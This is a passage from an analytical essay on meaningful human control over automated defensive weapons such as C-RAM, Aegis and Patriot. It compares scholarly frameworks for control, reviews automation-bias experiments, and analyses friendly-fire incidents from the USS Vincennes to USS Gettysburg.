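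This reply is in some tension with Schmitt and Thurnher's first premise, that the law contains no rule about who or what must choose a target. A critic can answer that this is exactly the sort of gap the clause is for. They could respond that the lack of a prohibition isn't always a gap, since the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still cover every attack. That response is convincing for a weapon aimed at missiles, where those rules address nearly everything people worry about, but less so for a weapon aimed at people, where the main complaint is that a machine made the decision, whether or not the target was lawful.

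Opponents also need evidence of what the public conscience demands. They have cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons, with active-duty troops the most opposed. Crootof objects that the questions described "completely autonomous" weapons making firing decisions with no human in the loop, and mentioned no programmed limits. Respondents may well have imagined a robot choosing people to kill, so their answers are weak evidence about a gun that shoots at missiles under a sailor's supervision.

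Crootof adds that nobody has criticised the existing systems under the Martens Clause. This is another argument from silence, but silence may count for more here because the dispute is about public feeling. She quotes a July 2014 Reuters report of "Iron Dome tourism", in which Israelis stayed outdoors to watch the interceptions when they should have been taking cover. They evidently did not find the system shocking, but it was protecting them. People endangered by it, such as passengers on an airliner mistaken for a missile, might have felt differently.

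## When supervision counts as control

IHL gives crews good reasons to keep someone at the console who can stop the gun, but it does not settle how much that person must be able to do. Diplomats and scholars usually discuss this as a question of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into use in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

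In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and, every time a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. Wiring the bulb directly to the weapon would have the same result.

A similar test works for a veto. Supervisors control an engagement if they would probably stop it when there was good reason to and probably let it continue when there was not. A supervisor who never presses the stop button fails the first half of this test, and one who presses it at random fails the second half, despite having a large effect on what happens.

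### What a real veto needs

Imagine a rocket-defence gun that is about to fire at a medical helicopter because its computer has classified the helicopter as a rocket. The supervisor can save the helicopter only if five conditions hold:

- *Time.* The supervisor can look, judge and act before the first round leaves the barrel.
- *Information.* Something within reach distinguishes the helicopter from a rocket, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a camera image. A supervisor who sees only the data the computer used will tend to repeat the computer's mistake.
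- *Understanding.* The supervisor knows how the system classifies objects and what it tends to get wrong, and so knows when to doubt it.
- *Authority.* Orders allow the supervisor to stop the gun without finding an officer first, and people who stop it wrongly but in good faith do not expect punishment.
- *Means.* The stop control works at once, and preferably on this one track. If it shuts down the whole battery, a supervisor under attack will hesitate to use it.

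Scholars have published similar lists. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, says a commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, participate mentally, and have time to deliberate and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control*, say operators should understand the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, and be able to scrutinise the machine instead of over-trusting it. They add that operators should be able to abort.

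Neither list includes authority, which is easy to overlook because it depends on the organisation rather than the equipment. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, explains that authority matters because people who cannot keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, for fear of being blamed.

A veto requires all five conditions at once, so small weaknesses compound. As an invented example, if each condition holds on 90 percent of occasions, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 percent of the time. If there is enough time on only 20 percent of occasions, the figure drops to 13 percent, and even perfect training, displays and orders could not raise it above 20 percent. A navy that improves its displays may therefore gain very little if its main problem is that missiles arrive too fast.

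### Control before the event

People can control a weapon that they cannot stop once it is released. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Neither can call the arrow back, but only the expert has meaningful control. In Devitt's account, control over a projectile depends on how long the decision takes to have its effect and what might go wrong in between.

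People exercise this earlier control over a counter-munition system mainly by limiting what types of target it can engage, where it can operate and for how long. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) describes how the commander of an Aegis ship chooses among settings called "doctrines". Depending on where the ship is, the commander can give the system more freedom against one kind of threat and require human approval for another. The commander's intent then governs what Aegis does, although the commander doesn't make every decision.

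Limiting the area reduces the harm a mistake can do, and a ship in open water can do this more easily than an army base beside a town. Limiting the duration reduces the number of chances for a mistake. Suppose a harmless object meets a gun's firing criteria once in every 2,000 hours on average. If the gun stays in automatic mode for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, the crew should expect 0.36 such encounters. If they use automatic mode for only two hours a day, they should expect 0.03 over the same month, but rockets may arrive in the other 22 hours of each day. The shorter period makes most sense where attacks follow a pattern, or where warning sensors give the crew enough time to switch the gun on.

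Limits set in advance cannot change when something unexpected happens, and a hurried supervisor can hardly respond to it either. A crew with almost no time to veto an engagement therefore needs tighter limits on target, area and duration than a crew with a minute to decide.

### One battery, six verdicts

The main accounts of control differ on how far limits set in advance can make up for a weak veto, as an invented case shows. A commander puts a C-RAM battery on a base beside a town into automatic mode and leaves it there for 30 days. The battery fires only at objects that move like a rocket or a shell, and it receives the flight paths of known aircraft. Operators working in shifts can stop it from a console, and they have about eight seconds to do so between a firm track and the first round. Armies have reportedly run C-RAM only for limited periods, so the 30 days make this a deliberately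 hard case.

**Sharkey's levels.** Sharkey sorts human control of weapons into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program picks the target and attacks with no person involved.

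Sharkey calls the first level ideal and thinks the second could be acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the other three. The battery is at level 4, so it fails. He argues that a short time to veto strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and leaves no room to doubt that output. He also objects that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody acts undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Having the crew approve each shot would not satisfy him, because that is level 3.

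Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, name C-RAM, along with Phalanx, MANTIS and Iron Dome, and say that these systems finish their work within seconds, so operators can do little to supervise them meaningfully "other than switch them on and off". They add that armed forces had so far used them in fairly uncluttered places without civilians, conditions that a base next to a town does not meet.

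Sharkey is right about the veto in this case, because eight seconds is too short for deliberation. But his levels don't account for what the weapon shoots at or how long it stays on. A presumption of civilian status gives little reason to hold fire against a mortar shell, and a battery that is on for ten minutes is rated at the same level as one that is on for a month.

Horowitz and Scharre object to two of the requirements, which also appeared in a 2014 statement by the campaign group that Sharkey chairs. They write that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a thrown stone. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with artillery, because the thrower has already chosen a target.

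Horowitz and Scharre based their own standard on how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons now. It has three essential components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for people to control the weapon effectively.

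Supervision can count as control without a person deciding on each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive systems as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and can turn it off if the context is no longer suitable. By this standard the battery is controlled on the first day, but by the twentieth that is doubtful unless someone has kept track of changes in air traffic and in the town.

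They argue that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. This limits their method, because anyone who accepts it will find it very hard to conclude that an existing weapon lacks control. Bode and Watts think that these same air defence systems have lowered the standard for control, so they would not accept current practice as the measure.

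*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper applies this theory to people, software and machine taken together, and sets two conditions for control. The *tracking* condition is that the whole system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition is that one can trace the outcome to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and can fairly answer for it.

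Tracking concerns what would happen if things were different, so for the battery it comes down to a pair of conditionals:

- If the object were a shell about to hit the base, the battery would fire.
- If there were a good reason to hold fire, the battery would hold fire.

A clean record does not prove that both are true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program relied on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A battery might likewise have a perfect record because every object that has flown past it on a shell-like path has been a shell.

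The battery responds to aircraft when it has their flight paths, but its computer receives no data about crowds. Suppose that on the twelfth day several thousand people gather for a festival where debris tends to fall. The commander would have good reason to restrict fire on that side, but the battery fails the tracking condition unless someone tells the crew and the crew changes the settings. An officer who talks to the town council might help much more than a faster supervisor at the console.

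Tracing can work even when nobody could have decided at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who normally defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. By analogy, operators who know that eight seconds is too short should say so before the shift starts. The battery probably passes if the commander understood its limits, but it may fail if a new commander takes over in the third week and nobody explains the settings.

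Philosophers still disagree about which reasons the system must respond to, and *Reasons for meaningful human control* criticises the tracking condition as ambiguous on this point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a refinement by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who sort reasons by how close they are to the action. An operator's intention to stop this track now is a "proximal" reason, while the commander's aim of protecting the base without endangering the town is more distant. A gun that obeys every press of the stop button may still work against the commander's aim, and it may also serve that aim through a whole raid in which nobody presses anything.

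In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against looking for one standard for all weapons. They think human control has to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, make accountability possible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. Their default is level 1 or 2 on Sharkey's scale, but states could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules. Level 4 might be acceptable for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS.

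States have not agreed on any exception for systems like this battery, so the stricter default applies until they do. The battery looks like a clear candidate for an exception because its gun is a Phalanx and the base is occupied. It also has none of the features that would count against it, which are loitering, learning and swarming.

Sharkey's level 4 gives the person "restricted time to veto". Amoroso and Tamburrini say they have modified his scale only slightly, but their level 4 has a supervisor "who retains the power to override" the weapon's choices and does not mention limited time. If eight seconds is too short for anyone to use that power, the battery is effectively at level 5, which they consider incompatible with meaningful control. The leniency of their model therefore depends on the supervisor being able to use the veto in practice. Requiring evidence of that for each system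 would be safer than exempting a system by name.

Some researchers would drop the word "control". Devitt, who introduced the alternative "meaningful human command", cites countermeasures against a missile attack as a case where machines act faster than people can follow. She proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later cannot decide. Before signing, the commander would study the system in exercises and in simulations slowed to a human pace. The commander would also have to be free from pressure or manipulation, know the relevant facts and be able to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities.

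Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model. She reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations rarely cover what happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that people can restrict it to a few functions. This reply suits a C-RAM battery well, since it does only one thing, but the town around it is less predictable. A month-long directive would need to specify what happens if there is a festival, a new helicopter route or a software update, and it should expire early if something happens that it doesn't cover.

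Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. They would extend "mission command", which many Western armies practise, to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and the limits and leaves the execution to subordinates. Accountability would rest more on the military unit's rules, training and checks, and less on one person's ability to override the machine.

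The battery passes this test fairly easily, because the commander has stated a purpose, set limits and delegated the firing. But it passes partly because it has none of the initiative that the proposal values. In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, a commander orders an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle meets a fallen tree, finds a detour that adds 7 percent and cannot get a message through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves afterwards. That is sensible for an ambulance, but a gun that exceeded its limits to serve the commander's wider purpose would be much more dangerous than one that stuck to them.

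The table compares the original case with a variant in which an officer checks the air traffic, the town and the settings at the start of every shift, then decides whether to leave the battery in automatic mode. The verdicts are inferences from each account.

| | One decision for the month | Decision renewed every shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Fails | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes at first, then doubtful | Passes |
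| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking once conditions change | Passes if the checks catch the changes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable only with an agreed exception and a usable override | The same |
| Devitt | Fails unless the directive foresaw the changes | Passes if the officer has prepared properly |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Probably passes | Passes |

Renewing the decision improves at least half of these verdicts, even though the operator still has only eight seconds. With a weapon this fast, an army can usually increase human control more through the daily check than through a better stop button.

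### When a supervisor makes things worse

Davidovic, a philosopher who also works on military ethics, questions whether people should always be in the loop. She argues that whether a system works better with or without a person is an empirical question. A ship's self-defence system in automatic mode has to act faster than a person can, and if a person makes it less safe, safety cannot justify keeping that person there. By the same reasoning, she accepts that people should confirm targets wherever this gives better results.

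A supervisor can stop wrong engagements and also right ones, and when a right one stops, the munition may get through. So supervision lowers the expected harm only if

(wrong engagements stopped × harm of each) > (right engagements stopped × harm of each).

If 10 of 1,000 engagements are wrong, a supervisor who stops half of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones prevents 5 errors and lets about 20 munitions through. The supervisor does more good than harm only if a wrong engagement is more than about four times as harmful as a munition getting through. These figures are all invented, and the next table varies them.

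| Per 1,000 engagements | Wrong shots stopped | Right shots stopped | How many times worse than a leak a wrong shot must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong; supervisor stops 50% of wrong and 2% of right | 5 | 19.8 | 4 |
| Same supervisor, better machine: 1 wrong | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 wrong; rushed supervisor stops 20% and 5% | 2 | 49.5 | 25 |
| 10 wrong; supervisor with more time stops 80% and 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

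The supervisor in the first row is quite good, as it is 25 times as likely to stop a wrong engagement as a right one. But right engagements are 99 times as common, so most of its stops are mistakes. As the machine improves, right engagements make up a larger share, and the supervisor has to get better at telling the two apart to be worth having.

Whether the threshold is met depends on what the system might engage by mistake and what a munition that gets through might hit. Suppose a mortar shell that gets through kills 0.1 people on average, because most shells land on open ground, and a wrongly engaged helicopter carries five people. The wrong engagement is then 50 times as harmful as the missed shell, which justifies even the rushed supervisor in the third row. On a warship, a missile that gets through might kill 30 sailors, and a wrongly engaged airliner might carry 200 people. The ratio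 is then about seven, which justifies the supervisor in the first row but not the rushed one. If the wrong target is a flock of birds, letting almost any munition through is more harmful.

"Harm" here means expected harm. Stopping a shot, whether correct or mistaken, makes no difference to harm if the gun would have missed. The real error rates have to come from tests and accidents, and they will differ between systems and crews.

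The simple formula understates the value of supervisors because it treats every engagement separately. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a faulty autonomous weapon could engage many wrong targets. Suppose all 10 wrong shots in the first row come from one software fault on one afternoon. A supervisor who notices after the second can switch the system off and prevent the other eight. While it is off, the system may miss only a few right engagements before the crew finds another way to defend the base. The ability to stop a run of mistakes is probably the best practical reason to keep a person at the console of a very fast weapon.

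Davidovic also argues that supervision can be an illusion even when operators have enough time. Developers test a system together with its operators, and when the two perform badly together, they often change the display or the training. In her example, testers reject correct recommendations whenever the target is next to something they mistake for a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers agree with the machine more often.

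In the formula, the change reduces the number of right engagements that operators stop. That is an improvement, but it may also leave them less able to notice a wrong one, because on another day the detail might have been a real school bus. After each change to the display, developers should report both rates, because how often operators agree with the machine does not show whether they are checking it.

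### Control for its own sake

The discussion so far treats supervision as a way to prevent harm. Many people think it also matters in itself that a human being takes part when force may kill someone. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates the two ideas, saying that human control is necessary both to comply with the law and "to satisfy ethical concerns". On this view, a human supervisor might be needed even if supervision slightly increased the expected harm.

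Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between an operator who picks one target and an operator who defines a set of targets using equally good information. She cares about which method works better. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous control is human control* suggests that if there are good reasons to want a minimum of human involvement, it may be better for states to recognise that as a separate requirement than to mix it up with control.

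Separating the two makes it easier to see how much harm involvement would add. In the first row of the table, if wrong shots and leaks were equally harmful, keeping the supervisor would add about 15 harmful events per 1,000 engagements. Some people on the base or in the town might accept a slightly higher risk so that a person takes part in each decision. Probably few would accept an increase that large, especially when that person has eight seconds and no new information.

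A hurried veto also provides little of what people value about human involvement. If passengers and residents deserve to have someone think about them before a weapon fires, an operator watching a track for eight seconds can barely do so. An officer who asks about helicopter routes and festivals before switching the battery to automatic has time to consider the people who might be harmed.

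## What experiments and accidents show about supervising operators

A supervisor reduces harm only by stopping enough wrong engagements without blocking too many correct ones. Nobody has published how often crews in combat do either, so the evidence has to come from laboratory tasks and inquiries into engagements that went wrong.

### Taking advice from an algorithm

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, all partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the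 teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had gone through extensive testing, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, they did so about 3.5 percentage points more often when the pictures were harder and about 1.7 points more often when the algorithm was described as thoroughly tested. Knowledge of AI made a larger difference. The predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

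The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants also found the task very hard, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, so these results are better evidence about novices than about trained crews.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested people closer to the real job. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier pictures, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the visible features.

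When the algorithm gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. The paper's raw figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent, apparently because they are percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

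Cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence of reliability. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets' result is encouraging because a good supervisor should trust a well-tested machine more than an untested one.

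Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that whatever keeps cadets from overtrusting a machine does not keep them from undertrusting it. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which comes to about 519 rounds. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the cadet's first answer must already have matched the advice, so a cadet who kept it was agreeing with the algorithm rather than rejecting its advice.

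The study can't establish that military training caused the cadets' better results. They took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots had become common in between. The cadets may also differ from other students in ways the researchers did not measure.

Neither experiment closely resembles a ship's control room. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made the advice easier to resist. The supervisor of an automatic gun, by contrast, sees a track that the computer has already labelled and has to find a reason to disagree with the label.

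### Missing what the machine misses

People can over-rely on a machine by following its bad advice or by failing to act because it gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could test only the first error. The second matters at least as much for a supervisor, who may spend hours watching a system work properly.

The best-known experiment on automation bias is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges clearly showed, these students responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds of the students with the aid followed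 it.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Their participants monitored a system while doing two other tasks. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate.

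This is a problem for supervised weapons because engineers want the gun to be right nearly every time. The students faced several failures in one session, but the gun's supervisor may go a whole career without seeing it wrongly select an airliner.

An army could train operators to miss fewer of the system's errors by inserting false targets into the display during training, so that they get used to finding some. Airport security staff get similar practice with fake weapons in X-ray images. But a crew trained to expect errors may also hold fire more often against real missiles, so an exercise would have to measure both how often crews miss errors and how often they wrongly hold fire.

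### Firing too late and firing too soon

The two most important naval cases happened in the Persian Gulf within 14 months of each other, and the first influenced the second.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian tanker. Stark carried a Phalanx, but the crew had not put it in automatic mode. They had followed the jet on radar for several minutes but did not expect an attack, because Iraq was not an enemy. The missiles took a minute or two to arrive, but the crew learned of them from a lookout only seconds before the first one hit.

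Automatic mode might not have saved USS Stark. Frigates of its class carry the Phalanx gun near the stern, and the missiles approached from closer to the bow, so the ship might have had to turn before the gun could fire. Still, the attack, which killed 37 of the ship's sailors, is the clearest case of the danger of failing to fire at a real threat, as opposed to firing at the wrong target.

The Navy then gave its commanders clearer rules on self-defence. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that commanders did "not have to be shot at before responding".

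On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Vincennes had Aegis, which combines radars, computers and missile launchers, but Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire, so by the usual definition a person was in the loop.

The plane was in the air for seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of it. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, commanding two other ships and dealing with a fouled gun. The plane had taken off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, was flying towards the ship, and did not answer radio warnings.

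Two mistakes inside the control room made the airliner look more dangerous. Shortly after take-off, a sailor's identification equipment picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters were using. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The sailor had pointed the query at the airport, and the area it covered did not move with the plane, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. He announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

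The second mistake concerned altitude. Rogers received correct figures until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed this too. But the plane was climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

The investigators found that Aegis had recorded the flight accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the data to match that expectation.

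The Aegis crew put both too little and too much faith in their equipment. They misread accurate altitude data, but they also relied on a misleading identification signal. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record does not support that description. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

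Crowe doubted that either mistake decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending an officer whose conduct he thought reasonable, so his view warrants some caution. But he was probably right that correcting one reading would not have changed the outcome. Rogers needed positive evidence that the plane was civilian, and he had little time to find any.

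Crowe recommended that the commander's large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew had to work out from successive altitude readings. Putting "ascending" beside the track would have taken the operators no extra time, and it might have ended the false report as soon as someone made it.

### Aegis again, 36 years later

Another American cruiser made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One fighter's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third fighter but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

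Again the captain decided to fire. His crew had taken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles like those the ships had faced earlier that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several technical failures behind this:

- The ship's identification equipment, which should have recognised the fighters, was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it.
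- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly failed. That evening it was down for about three hours.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement.
- A radar aircraft overhead, which might have filled the gap, had radar problems of its own.

The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system accurately labelled the two jets "unknown", but a sailor who thinks the identification equipment works will take that label as a sign that the aircraft failed to answer. The equipment was not working properly that night, so the label meant very little.

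The sailors could watch the screen carefully and still make mistakes because they did not know which parts of the system to distrust. Other ships had the same problem. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the fault between Aegis and the identification equipment existed "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

Investigators blamed people as well as equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available, and that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that subordinates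 did not challenge the captain firmly enough. Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

People can be slow to react even to plain evidence of a mistake, as they were in the minutes after the launch. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had called a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A supervisor who notices one error can sometimes prevent the next, but here the second missile left within about a minute of the first, well before anyone intervened.

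Two other recent friendly-fire cases resemble this one less than their headlines suggest, and neither is evidence about supervising an automatic defence. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three American fighters in March 2026 to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But people familiar with the matter believe at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. That would make it a pilot's error. In early December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft targeted it, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). Both cases suggest that friendly fire is common when many aircraft, drones and missiles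 share the same sky, whether a person or a machine identifies the target.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The system had misclassified the aircraft, and the crews had been taught to trust it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On the screen, the plane seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The battery crew queried it and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

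The inquiry found weaknesses that long predated the crew's decision to fire. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world, when narrower criteria based on what Iraq might have would have been safer. The crew had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited its access to the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the plane's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it, but it is hard to recommend waiting to people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

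The second case, on 2 April, involved automatic fire. Patriot radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible attack. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers removed the last obstacle to firing. It launched two missiles, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The officer was on the loop but did not realise that the order amounted to permission to shoot.

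The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

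The Board also gave a rough measure of Patriot's successes, which most of these cases lack. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each enemy missile. With so much friendly traffic, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If the radars classified 99.99 percent of sorties correctly but mistook the remaining one in 10,000 for missiles, they would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, and a crew that fired at every alarm would fire on about four friendly aircraft.

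The actual count was two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. That rate is dreadful, but it comes from one short war and a system that targeted both aircraft and missiles, so applying it to a Phalanx at sea would be a mistake.

John Hawley, the psychologist who worked on Patriot, studied the shootings for the Army. He blamed two decisions made before the war. The Army had automated the system's functions one by one without working out what this left the operators to do. It had then trained them mostly in routine drills, which taught them to carry out procedures quickly but gave them little practice in judging whether the machine was right. Tests had already exposed problems with how Patriot classified tracks, but the Army neither solved them nor made sure that crews knew about them. Hawley described the result as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

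Hawley doesn't think putting a person back in control is enough, because supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a manual one. The supervisor has to understand the tactical situation and the machine's weaknesses, and stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. An untrained person who can stop the system may be little better than no supervisor at all. In his 2017 essay, Hawley was still worried that the Army was not giving crews enough time to develop the expertise they need.

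This fits the laboratory evidence fairly well. The West Point cadets, who had studied both AI and military decision-making, followed bad advice less than half as often as other young people. But they could also check the advice by looking at a wing, while the Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen and no picture of the plane.

### A misaligned launcher near Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a response.

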